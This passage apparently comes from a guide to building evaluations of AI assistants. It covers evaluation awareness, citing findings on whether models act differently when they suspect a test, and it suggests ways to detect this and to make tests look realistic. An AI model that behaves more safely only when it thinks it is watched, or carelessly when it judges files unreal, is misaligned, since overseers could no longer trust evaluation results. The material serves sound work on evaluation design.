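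The evidence on whether models behave differently when they suspect a test is mixed. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that open models behaved much the same whether or not they wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. Aranguri and Bloom found that such remarks were associated with safer behaviour across models and caused Kimi K2.5 to refuse more often. Suspicion could also make an agent less careful if it concludes that no real files are at risk. OpenAI's rule that its models should treat side effects as real, even in what looks like a simulation, addresses that possibility.

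The designer can look for remarks about tests in the model's reasoning at each step and compare the slope with and without the runs that contain them. This would miss some cases, because models that Deckenbach and colleagues (cited in the same paper) trained on documents describing how evaluations work then scored as safer without mentioning a test. She can also ask several people to guess which versions are tests, and rewrite any step they pick out more often than the rest. For example, she could put the backup in an ordinary list of old items that the manager wants to clear, at the same position as the draft in step 1.

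The designer can also check the ladder's results with a pilot in the firm. If the assistant asks before 40% of risky deletions in the ladder but before only 10% of comparable ones on the real drive, she should distrust the 40% figure. The pilot would give her very few cases for the top step, because a firm seldom comes close to deleting its only backup.
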